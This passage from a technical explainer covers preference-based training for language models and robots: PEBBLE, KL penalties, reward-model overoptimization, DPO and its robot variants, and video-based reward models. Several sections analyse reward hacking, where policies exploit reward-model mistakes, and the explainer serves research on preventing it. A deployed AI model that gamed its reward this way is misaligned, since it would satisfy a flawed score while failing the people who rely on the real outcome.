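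In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) fixed this by recomputing the reward of every stored step each time new labels changed the reward model.

They also had the robot explore for 10,000 steps with no task before asking raters any questions. During this phase, the robot earns more reward the further its current state is from the most similar states it has already visited. As a result, the first clips raters see show a variety of movements instead of random flailing.

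With 1,400 labels from a script, PEBBLE matched the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward, on a simulated cheetah, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. An updated version of the 2017 method, with 1,400 or 2,100 labels, did worse than its own algorithm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also performed about as well as training on the true reward on six robot-arm tasks. In tests of PEBBLE's components on the four-legged robot, rescoring improved performance considerably, and exploration added a further gain. Exploration also improved the older method on two of the three walking tasks.

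The researchers then acted as raters themselves. The Hopper learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, down from about 900 in 2017. The two-legged walker had earned the maximum hand-written reward while using only one leg. With 200 human comparisons, it learned a gait that used both.

Rescoring keeps old experience consistent with the latest reward model, but that model can still be wrong about movements nobody has judged. PEBBLE therefore has to keep collecting human judgments as the robot improves.

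### A price on drifting

Language models start out competent, which allows a different remedy: keep the policy close to where it began. Ziegler and colleagues trained theirs on the reward model's score minus a charge for drifting:

$$\text{adjusted reward} = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The trained policy gives the response probability $\pi(y|x)$, the starting model gives it $\rho(y|x)$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If a response has become ten times as likely as it was under the starting model, the logarithm is 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty subtracts 0.23 points. If a response has become less likely, the term adds a small bonus instead. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler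 (KL) divergence, which is measured in nats and is zero only when the two models give the same probabilities.

For a given reward and price, the best possible policy has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y|x) \propto \rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives a dull answer 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, and their scores are 1 and 2. Only the difference in scores matters, so with $\beta = 0.5$ the weights are 0.9 and $0.1 \times e^{2} \approx 0.74$, and the good answer's share rises to 45%. At that point the dull answer earns $1 - 0.5\log(0.55/0.9) \approx 1.25$ after the adjustment and the good one earns $2 - 0.5\log(0.45/0.1) \approx 1.25$, so the policy has nothing to gain by favouring either. (Adding a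 constant to every score multiplies every weight equally and changes nothing, so the missing zero does no harm here.)

The starting model would also give a nonsensical answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores that answer at 4.

| Price $\beta$ | Dull answer | Good answer | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 23% | 0.002% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 45% | 0.02% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 84% | 2.5% |
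| 0.1 | almost 0% | 0.02% | 99.98% |

The penalty for moving away from the starting policy must be small enough for the policy to learn most of what the raters taught, but large enough to stop it from exploiting a single scoring mistake. The right size depends on how large the reward model's mistakes are, which nobody knows in advance.

Ziegler and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For the style tasks they instead chose a target distance, 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness, and a program adjusted $\beta$ by at most 2% at a time to keep the policy there. Where they knew the reward exactly, they could also compare their policies with the formula. A significant gap remained after the usual two million practice continuations, but longer training largely closed it.

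The penalty keeps the policy's responses varied and within the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In the style experiments it was also part of the task, because raters judged only whether a continuation was happy or descriptive, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

### Online, batch and offline labels

A penalty can be combined with fresh labels, as Ziegler and colleagues did for summaries. In their *online* runs, the policy kept producing new summaries for raters while it trained, and the program rebuilt the reward model 19 times. As in 2017, the schedule called for more labels early on, and three quarters of those due after the start had arrived by the halfway point. In their *offline* runs, raters labeled only summaries by the original model.

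When each model used 60,000 labels, raters preferred the online model's summaries to the offline model's. The paper gives inconsistent rates for Reddit posts, with 71% in the introduction and 64% in the table of human evaluations. The table gives 65% for news. I would trust the table because it also includes the matching figure for the offline model.

Even the 64% result calls for some caution. In the same table, the Reddit model with 60,000 labels lost to the one with 30,000, by 40% to 60%, so chance differences between runs can be about as large as the online advantage. The researchers themselves say that a gap in ROUGE, the word-overlap score, may be "largely noise". The raters also liked copied sentences, so their preference may show only that the online model had learned their tastes more thoroughly. However, the researchers did notice that the offline model's summaries were often inaccurate.

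Despite this result, they decided against online labels for future work. Their system gathered labels, trained the reward model and trained the policy all at once, and a bug in any part broke the whole run. They could often debug it only by switching to offline training for a while. The quick turnaround had also made poor raters hard to catch. They proposed *batches*: collect labels, train the reward model, freeze it while the policy trains, then collect labels on the new policy's output and repeat. Stiennon and colleagues did roughly this in 2020, retraining on all the labels collected so far, though they changed the procedure as they went. (They call their arrangement "offline", which is confusing, because their labels did include summaries from newer policies.)

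When preferences are collected in batches, each reward model has to stay reliable for longer, so researchers need to know how far the policy can safely change before the next batch.

### How far one reward model can go

Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against one early reward model, progressively lowering the KL penalty to allow more optimization, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, people's approval fell while the predicted approval kept rising, and for the most heavily optimized policies the reward model was anti-correlated with human preference. They mention that other researchers had seen similar behaviour in rewards learned for robots.

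Metrics that aren't learned, such as ROUGE, also become less reliable as the policy changes. ROUGE agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation-trained model, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the model trained on human feedback. The learned reward models still agreed with raters 62% of the time on summaries from the model trained on human feedback.

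Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of people, because mapping the whole curve with human judgments would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

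They used two kinds of optimization. One was reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n*, leaves the policy unchanged, has it write $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model and on the method. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, for instance, the best-of-n score peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses, and is back to zero at $d = 4$. The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement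 learning formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimization, which have no separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues discuss two explanations. The first is that high scores are partly luck. If the reward model's errors were random and as widely spread as the true differences in quality, a response that scored 4 points above average would be only about 2 points better in true quality. Luck therefore makes true quality rise more slowly than the score, but never makes it fall. The second explanation is that some responses are unlike anything in the reward model's training data, as with the 300-word answers. Gao and colleagues think these responses are the main reason true quality falls.

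Larger reward models and more labels both delayed the decline. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger policies didn't overoptimize faster, although the researchers tried only two sizes.

They found that, at any given distance from the starting model, a policy trained with the KL penalty had the same gold score as one trained without it. The penalty only stopped the policy from moving further, so it worked like ending training early. (DeepSeek did this more bluntly by using preference-based rewards only for the last 400 steps.) They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty can keep a policy from going past its peak gold score but can't raise that peak.

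Fresh labels should help. If the policy covers the same distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, the formula predicts that the gold model's score will be $b\,d\log k$ higher. With $b = 0.25$ and $d = 4$, two rounds add 0.69 points, four add 1.39 and eight add 2.08. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. The researchers didn't test the prediction, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. More rounds also couldn't have exposed rater mistakes in this experiment, because the gold model stood in for the raters and was correct by definition.

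### Fresh answers, old judgments

More recent studies often use "online" in a narrower sense. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with direct preference optimization, using a ready-made reward model to pick the best and worst of several responses. They kept the reward model fixed and varied only how often they replaced old responses with new ones from the current policy.

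| Responses come from | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|
| No further training | 27.3% |
| The starting model only | 53.2% |
| The current policy, updated every 10 steps | 81.6% |
| The current policy, updated every step | 83.1% |

A language model judges the responses on AlpacaEval, so these aren't human verdicts. But the same pattern appeared in mathematics, where a program checked the answers. On a standard set of 500 problems, accuracy was 53.7% with old responses and 57% to 59% with fresh ones, even when the responses were refreshed only every 100 steps.

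A check against the correct answer stays reliable as the policy changes, so some of the benefit of online training must come from training the policy on its own current mistakes rather than from keeping the reward reliable. The results also support using batches, because refreshing every ten steps worked about as well as every step.

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that training a model on pairs of its own responses was not always effective, and that pairs from a quite different model could work better. It concludes that the variety and quality of the responses also matter, and that distribution shift may not be the main factor.

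Other researchers have gone back to updating the reward model during training. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a general move in this direction and proposes a method that uses the policy's latest responses to improve the reward model at every step, then scores those responses with the improved model. This is close to the three simultaneous processes of 2017, except that the 2017 updates came from people watching new clips, while these are self-supervised. Such updates can keep the reward model up to date with what the policy writes. But if the reward model and the policy share a mistake, such as a bias toward confident errors, I don't see how the updates could reveal it without input from someone outside the loop.

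### What holds a robot policy in place

New attempts are much harder to collect on a physical robot than in a simulator or in text, which is a reason to train on stored recordings alone. The policy itself then suffers from distribution shift. *RENEW* (2026) explains that the policy may have to act in situations the recordings barely cover, and that its errors compound because nobody collects the data that would correct them. A policy that plans with a learned model of the world can also exploit events that the model wrongly predicts.

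A robot foundation model starts with some competence, as GPT-2 did, so training can keep the policy close to the original model. Engineers could freeze the pretrained network and train only a small addition to it. They could also keep an *imitation loss*, as Ibarz and colleagues did in Atari. This loss pushed the estimated value of the expert's action above that of every other action by a set margin, and the expert's games stayed in the program's memory permanently. This method constrains the policy only in situations the expert encountered, and it can do harm when the expert plays badly, as on Enduro.

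People can also intervene directly. Ibarz and colleagues cite work from 2018 that used human feedback to block unsafe actions, not to teach a reward. A human overseer can catch dangers that the reward model misses, but has to anticipate them and react in time. A robot may already have caused damage by the time a rater compares clips of its behavior, whereas an overoptimized summary does no damage until somebody relies on it.

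The KL penalty would be easy to carry over to any policy that outputs action probabilities, but it measures how much those probabilities change, not how much harm the change does. A robot might make 100 small movements, each of which it can perform in two equally harmless ways. The original policy picks each way half the time, and a new policy prefers one of them 70% of the time. The divergence is about 0.08 nats per movement, or 8.2 in total. A second new policy behaves exactly like the original except at one moment, beside a wine glass, where it turns towards the glass 50% of the time instead of 1%. Its divergence is only 1.6 nats, so the harmless policy's penalty is about five times that of the policy that breaks the glass in half of its attempts.

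Gao and colleagues make the same point about text. A policy can drift far without affecting quality, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. But in text any damage has to appear in the words, and the policy's probabilities are probabilities of those words. The damage a robot does also depends on things that aren't in its action probabilities, such as whether there is a glass next to the arm.

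*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes penalizing differences in which states the policy reaches and the actions it takes in them. One of its examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The designer wants short commutes but rewards average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. When a policy optimizes speed, that correlation breaks down, and commutes end up longer than before training.

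They also replace the KL divergence with the *chi-squared divergence*, which penalizes visits to states that the original policy almost never reached much more heavily. If the share of attempts that end with a broken glass rises from 1% to 50%, the KL divergence between the outcomes is 1.6 and the chi-squared divergence is about 24. If it rises from 0.01% to 50%, the values are 3.9 and about 2,500.

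In tests on traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a language model, penalizing changes in the states a policy visits gave better true results than the standard penalty on changes in its actions. In some settings, the researchers had trouble finding any action penalty that prevented reward hacking and still left room for improvement. None of the tests involved a physical robot, and the method needs another network to estimate how the visited states differ, which would be harder from camera images. Because the penalty depends on familiarity rather than safety, it would penalize a robot for reaching a clean, empty shelf it had never visited before, but not for breaking glasses as often as the original policy did.

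## Training the policy directly on preferences

A formula gives the best policy for a given reward under a KL penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, inverted this formula to find the reward that a given policy implies. Raters' choices can then train the policy directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

### Solving for the reward

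Written out in full, the formula is

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

As before, $\rho$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the price of drifting from it. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible responses to prompt $x$ add up to 1. Computing it would mean scoring every possible response, which is hopeless for text. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

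$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.5$, training cut the dull answer's share from 90% to 55% and raised the good one's from 10% to 45%. The first term is about −0.25 for the dull answer and 0.75 for the good one. Adding the second term, which is 1.25 for both, gives the original scores of 1 and 2.

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels and nobody has to compute it. If the rater preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

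$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\rho(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\rho(y_l|x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is direct preference optimization (DPO). In the example the difference is 1, so the formula predicts that 73% of raters will pick the good answer, as the original scores would. Training on each comparison raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, with a stronger push when the policy ranks the two in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

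Direct preference optimization (DPO) can drop the normalizing term $Z(x)$ because it shifts the rewards of all responses to a prompt by the same amount, which doesn't change the optimal policy under a KL penalty. In tests on sentiment, summaries and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning on a learned reward and was much simpler to run.

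### A shared starting point

If the two responses answered different prompts, two different constants would remain in the formula. Suppose a rater prefers a good answer to an easy question over the best possible answer to a very hard one. DPO would treat the second answer as a poor response to its prompt and make it less likely.

For a robot, the equivalent of the prompt is the whole starting situation, and no two real episodes start exactly alike. The towel is crumpled differently, or the cup stands a centimetre further away. If one episode is preferred because the cup was easier to reach, DPO credits the robot's movements instead. The 2017 clips had unmatched starts, so they would have been poorly suited to DPO.

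DPO's formula also assumes that training can make each response more or less likely independently of the others. That holds for text but not for robots, because what happens to a robot depends partly on chance. A robot can choose how to grasp a wet cup, but not whether the cup slips. If an episode is preferred because of a lucky outcome, DPO still makes all of its actions more likely.

### Contrastive preference learning

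Five months after DPO, *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar loss from robotics, starting from the regret model of preferences. Its authors came from both the text and robotics lines of research. Rafailov, DPO's lead author, proposed the key step. His co-authors included Knox, who had argued for the regret model, and Sadigh, who had worked on choosing which questions to ask people about driving.

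The key step comes from a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. There, the best policy and the optimal advantage determine each other:

$$\pi^*(a|s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a|s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much variety is worth. The regret model scores a clip by adding up its advantages. Replacing each advantage with $\alpha \log \pi$ gives

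$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\sum_1 \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t|s_t)}}{e^{\sum_1 \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t|s_t)} + e^{\sum_2 \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t|s_t)}}.$$

With $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ equal to 1, the exponentials are products of probabilities. Suppose the policy assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 to the two actions in one clip, and 0.1 and 0.2 to those in the other. The products are 0.2 and 0.02, so the formula gives the first clip a 91% chance of being preferred.

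The two clips no longer have to start in the same state. An advantage measures an action against what was possible in that state, so a clip gets no credit for an easy start. The action probabilities in each state must also add up to 1, which removes the unknown constant. DPO is the special case in which both clips last one step and begin in the same state. This depends on raters judging clips by regret, which means making allowance for a hard start.

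Hejna and colleagues tested contrastive preference learning on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using 64-step clips from policies that succeeded about half the time. The main baseline learned a reward from the same labels and then ran reinforcement learning on the stored attempts. With 10,000 comparisons and the simulator's own state as input, contrastive preference learning beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. With camera images as input, it did about as well as the baseline. A script then compared every possible pair among 2,500 clips, which gave about three million comparisons, far more than people could supply. With these labels, contrastive preference learning beat the baseline from images on four tasks and tied on one. Training from images took 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for the baseline, and used less than a quarter as many parameters.

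The script labelled the clips by estimated regret, which suits the method. Results with human labels were more mixed. On four datasets of walking and hopping robots, with 100 or 500 human comparisons each, the method averaged 85 points, compared with 80 for an ordinary learned reward and 88 for Preference Transformer. It was the best by far on one Hopper dataset and the worst by far on one dataset for the two-legged walker. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walker's labels didn't follow regret, because one person produced them using rules planned in advance.

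### GRAPE and whole trajectories

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a robot foundation model that maps images and an instruction to actions. OpenVLA, a widely used open model with 7 billion parameters, divides each of its seven dimensions of movement into 256 levels and predicts one level for each as if it were a word. It therefore gives every action a probability, as a language model does for text, so DPO needs little adaptation.

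*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applied it to whole trajectories by summing $\log(\pi/\rho)$ over every step. The formula assumes that the two trajectories being compared start from the same state. Models, rather than people, supply the comparisons. A vision-language model divides the task into stages and marks key points in the scene, and a language model writes a cost function for each stage, for example one that penalises collisions. Each attempt's score combines how low its costs were, whether it succeeded, and how probable it was under the policy. *GRAPE* pairs the best attempts at each task with the worst, trains the policy on the pairs, and repeats the process with new attempts.

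On a real robot, with 300 trials across 30 tasks, the results were:

| Training of OpenVLA | Familiar tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 45% | 32.3% |
| DPO on single steps | 50% | 39.3% |
| GRAPE | 67.5% | 50.3% |

GRAPE's careful scoring raised its success rate in simulation to 43%, from 35% when the program paired random successes with random failures. When the score left out how likely the policy was to produce each attempt, the rate fell to 39%. This is a little surprising, because rewarding a policy for what it already tends to do could just as easily reinforce its mistakes.

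Changing the cost functions also changed how the robot behaved. The original model collided in 53% of real-world attempts. A version trained for safety collided in 30%, while a version trained for efficiency took about 12% fewer steps but collided in 58%. *FDPP* (2025), which tunes another kind of robot policy to human preferences, likewise found that the effect on task performance depended on which preference it added.

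### Takeovers as judgments

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, object that GRAPE needs paired trajectories under the same conditions. They consider this infeasible in the real world, where a robot can't undo a push and try again. Their method, action preference optimization, doesn't need pairs.

A person watches the robot work and takes over when it gets into trouble. The program labels the ten actions before each takeover as undesirable and everything else, including the person's corrections, as desirable. (Their real robot's demonstrations ran at 20 actions per second. At that rate ten actions last half a second, so the rule can miss the start of a mistake that the operator was slow to notice.) The loss is based on KTO, which uses labels of this kind. With $r = \log(\pi/\rho)$ for an action, training raises

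$$\lambda_D\,\sigma(r - z_0) \ \text{for desirable actions}, \qquad \lambda_U\,\sigma(z_0 - r) \ \text{for undesirable ones}.$$

Without a second action to subtract, the formula uses $z_0$, the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started from, as the point of comparison. The probability of a good action should increase by more than this general drift, and that of a bad action by less.

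The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ deal with a peculiarity of action tokens. If the right level is 128, predicting 129 moves the arm almost perfectly and predicting 250 may knock over a glass, but as tokens both are simply wrong. The program therefore converts the predicted tokens back into a movement and measures its distance from the recorded one. Dividing by the total distance in the batch gives each action a share $w$, and the weights are

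$$\lambda_D = 1 - e^{-\beta_D w}, \qquad \lambda_U = e^{-\beta_U w}.$$

If both constants were 5, a good action would have a weight of 0.86 when $w = 0.4$ and 0.22 when $w = 0.05$, while a bad action would have weights of 0.14 and 0.78, respectively. Training therefore concentrates on good movements the policy still gets badly wrong and on bad movements it still comes close to making.

Xia and colleagues collected 50 attempts with takeovers for each of four simulated tasks and compared ways of learning from them:

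| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA after imitation | 40.5% |
| Imitating the corrections as well | 39.0% |
| DPO | 37.0% |
| GRAPE's trajectory loss | 41.5% |
| KTO | 43.5% |
| Action preference optimization | 48.0% |

DPO did worst, but the test was hardly fair because its "bad" actions were the policy's own predictions with random noise added, rather than real mistakes. GRAPE's loss did less well here than in GRAPE's own study, but this test didn't use GRAPE's scoring to choose the pairs.

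On a real robot that had to fit a square onto a stick, 20 attempts with takeovers raised success from 65% to 85%. With the stick in new positions, success rose from 25% to 55%, and with a new tablecloth, from 10% to 30%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so a five-point difference is one trial. Still, success rose in all four conditions, while imitating the corrections did not raise it in any of them.

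### Matching words to movements

In some robot models, one part turns an instruction such as "put all the blocks in a vertical line" into a smaller one, such as "move the green circle near to the green star", and another part carries it out. The robot's movement may not match the smaller instruction, which would mislead anyone who relied on that instruction to understand the robot.

In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026) had a hierarchical model generate several instruction-trajectory pairs for the same scene. A separately trained network ranked them by how well the instruction, trajectory and image matched, and the best and worst became the preferred and rejected examples. They then trained the model on these examples with SimPO, a variant of DPO that scores a response by its average log-probability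 per token and doesn't need a copy of the starting model in memory.

The movements were about as good as with full supervised training, which requires people to write out the smaller instructions. But the preference loss updated only the part that writes the instructions, so it can teach the robot to describe or choose its next step better, but not to move better when the instruction is already right.

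In *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026) found that a robot's actions depended more strongly on the camera image in successful attempts than in failed ones. They used preferences on a track-following practice task to strengthen that dependence before ordinary training.

### Policies without usable probabilities

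Every loss so far needs the probability of an action, which many newer robot models can't readily compute. A model such as π0.5 starts from random numbers and turns them into a short sequence of movements in about ten steps. At each step, a network predicts which way to shift the numbers. This is called *flow matching*, and diffusion policies work similarly. Computing the exact probability of one movement requires tracking how the whole process stretches and squeezes the space of possible movements, which is far too slow for training.

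The usual way round this borrows the error from the network's original training. A program blends a recorded movement $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $a_t = (1-t)\epsilon + ta$. The right direction from the noise to the movement is $a - \epsilon$, and the network predicts a direction $v$. The error is small for movements the policy is likely to make, so its negative can stand in for the log-probability:

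$$\log \pi(a|s) \approx -\,\text{average of } \lVert v(a_t, t, s) - (a - \epsilon)\rVert^2 .$$

Liu (2026), in *CrossVLA*, used this substitute in DPO and reports an average gain of 1.15 percentage points for π0.5 on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, from the model's published success rate of 96.85% to 98.0%. But the model also averaged 98.0% when Liu tested it before any preference training. For OpenVLA, he reports a gain of 10.4 points over his own test of the original model, to 73.2%, but the published rate for the original is 76.5%. He attributes his low baseline to the settings used to generate actions. Training with the substitute evidently doesn't break a good policy, but these figures are weak evidence that it improves one.

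*FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same substitute on a real two-armed robot, with a practical way to give both trajectories the same start. When the robot makes a mistake, the operator rewinds it to just before the mistake. A headset shows the camera image from that moment so that the operator can put the objects back by hand. The operator then steers the robot through the correct movement. The robot's failed segment is the rejected trajectory, and the operator's correction is the preferred one. The method works only when the objects can be put back, as with a dropped pen cap but not spilled water.

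The two trajectories separate after their first moment, so later states on the failed one have no good action to compare with. The program generates one, a smooth curve that leads back to the operator's path. On four tasks, including capping a pen and plugging in a USB connector, this method had the highest success rate of the five methods Wu and colleagues tested, which included GRAPE's trajectory loss. Each result covers three training runs with 100 attempts per run, far more than in most real-robot studies.

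Other researchers have kept reinforcement learning and changed how it handles probabilities. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses the change in the same training error to measure how much an update changes the policy. Flow-GRPO, which *JKO-GRPO* (2026) describes, adds randomness to each generation step so that the step's probability is easy to compute. These methods need a reward and a great many new attempts, which is why *π_RL* (2025) still trains in simulation. It reports large gains over imitation on simulated benchmarks.

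### When both probabilities fall

DPO's loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the preferred response and the rejected one. Training can widen that gap while making both less likely, which shifts probability to responses that nobody has judged. Hejna and colleagues show that their own method has the same weakness, using an example with three possible actions in which raters have compared only the first two and like them equally. A policy that picks each of those two half the time fits the data perfectly, but so does one that picks each of them 10% of the time and the third action 80% of the time.

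Wu and colleagues describe a failure in flow models, whose movements can drift far from both the preferred and the rejected ones. A robot might, for example, lunge across the table.

Hejna and colleagues address this by multiplying the rejected clip's total by a number $\lambda$ below 1. In the example, where both policies had a loss of 0.69, setting $\lambda = 0.5$ gives the sensible policy a loss of 0.88 and the other a loss of 1.43, so training favours actions that appear in the data. Wu and colleagues instead add a penalty that grows as either action's implied reward moves away from zero. The difference between implied rewards of 1 and −1 is the same as between −4 and −6, so DPO gives both pairs the same loss, but the penalty is about 1.6 for the first pair and 5.0 for the second.

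Adding imitation to preference training helps too. Wu and colleagues also train directly on the operator's corrections. In *VL-DPO* (2026), a study of self-driving cars, DPO alone raised the score based on human preferences but made the predicted paths less accurate. Combining DPO with imitation of the path people rated best raised that score from about 7.4 to 8.1 and reduced the average path error from 3.8 to 2.9. Labels from a vision-language model gave a slightly higher preference score than human labels (8.1 against 8.0) but a larger path error.

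The 2024 work on direct methods showed that skipping the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. Stored preference pairs also still go out of date as the policy changes. GRAPE and FlowPRO both respond by collecting new attempts in rounds. In each of FlowPRO's later rounds, 70% of the training examples come from the newest corrections, 15% from older ones and 15% from the original demonstrations, so that the robot doesn't relearn old mistakes or forget what it could already do.

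The output of a direct method is also hard to reuse on a different robot. The policy contains an implied reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\rho)$, but that reward scores one robot's own actions. An arm with different joints would need new comparisons, even to fold the same towel.

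## General reward models for robots

A reward computed from video avoids that problem, since a folded towel looks much the same whichever arm folded it. Several teams have trained *general reward models*, which take a video and an instruction such as "fold the towel" and output a score, even for robots and tasks that weren't in the training data. Most of these models learn largely from a signal that doesn't involve comparisons.

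### Progress labels

That signal is the *progress label*. Someone records a successful demonstration, and a program labels frame $t$ of $T$ with $t/T$. In a 50-frame video of a robot putting a cup on a shelf, frame 10 gets 0.2, frame 25 gets 0.5 and the last frame gets 1. The labels require no human work beyond the demonstration, and every frame has one, whereas a comparison yields a single bit for two clips. They also fix the constant that comparisons leave undetermined, because 0 means "not started" and 1 means "finished".

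The labels are only approximate even for successful attempts. If the operator hesitates for ten frames, the label rises by 0.2 without any progress on the task. Many operators also keep recording after the task is done, so if the cup reaches the shelf at frame 40, the label for the finished task is 0.8.

The formula works much worse on failed attempts. Suppose the robot lifts the cup, drops it at frame 30 and pushes it around the floor until frame 50. The formula would give the last frame a progress label of 1. A person could draw a more sensible curve by hand, but that is slow, and two people might disagree about whether a cup on the floor represents less progress than one still on the table. Training only on successes avoids the need to label failures, but every training example then shows rising progress, so the model may well give a rising score to a robot that fails.

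### Teaching a score to fall

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, created examples of failure by reversing parts of successful demonstration videos. Their program plays a demonstration up to some frame, then plays the few frames before it in reverse with decreasing progress labels, so that a robot that has just grasped a cup appears to let go of it. The program also pairs videos with the wrong instruction and labels every frame 0. The network could still have learned to predict progress from each frame's position in the video, so the researchers marked only the first frame's position. When a robot practised a new task, a person still had to signal each success.

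In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to grade a whole attempt from 1 to 5. They made examples of failure by keeping a video and changing its instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failed attempt at cleaning the pot. They also cut successful videos short. Training without these artificial failures raised the smaller model's average error from 0.85 to 1.45 points. When a robot arm practised with the larger model's grades as rewards, its success rate rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. With a person's rewards it reached 75% and 90%. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

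In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 35 million samples to judge the change in progress between two moments of an attempt at a task. The model outputs a "hop" between −1 and 1. A positive hop is the fraction of the remaining distance to the goal that was covered, and a negative hop is the fraction of earlier progress that was lost. If progress starts at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, a hop of 0.5 raises it to 0.7, and a hop of −0.5 then lowers it to 0.35.

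The robot model described in *π∗0.6* (2025) learns from its own attempts, good and bad. A value function, built from a pretrained vision-language model, estimates the return still to come. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 reward models, reports that this function learns from the returns that actually followed, so a failed attempt needs no hand-drawn curve. The program then tags each recorded action by whether its estimated advantage is high enough, and the policy learns to imitate the actions with the tag as an extra input. According to *ExToken* (2026), this approach can use poor attempts without the usual policy-gradient training.

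### Robometer's three losses

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) brought comparisons back to general reward models for robots in March 2026. Its training data included 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 types of robot, with some videos of people. That total is slightly inflated because it counts each labelled piece of a long recording, and sometimes each of several camera views, as a separate trajectory. About 140,000 of the trajectories come from collections that mix successes with failures, and nearly three quarters of those 140,000 are simulated.

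The model is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters and three small networks added to it. For each training example it works as follows:

1. It reads the instruction and eight frames of the first video. After each frame, it puts out an estimate of progress and a probability that the task is complete, using only that frame and earlier ones.
2. It reads eight frames of the second video.
3. With both videos in view, it puts out a number $z$ that says which one carries out the instruction better.

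Training lowers the sum of three losses:

$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{progress}} + L_{\text{success}} + L_{\text{preference}}.$$

The progress loss applies mainly to successful first videos, where $t/T$ makes sense. The range from 0 to 1 is divided into ten levels, and the network gives each level a probability, so it can assign weight to both "barely started" and "nearly done". The success loss is an ordinary yes-or-no loss for each frame, and skips ambiguous frames close to completion.

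The preference loss is the familiar cross-entropy, with

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

In the summed-reward formula, $z$ is the difference between the two clips' total rewards. Here the network computes $z$ directly from both videos together, without using rewards. It could therefore rank A above B, B above C and C above A, which no set of summed rewards can produce.

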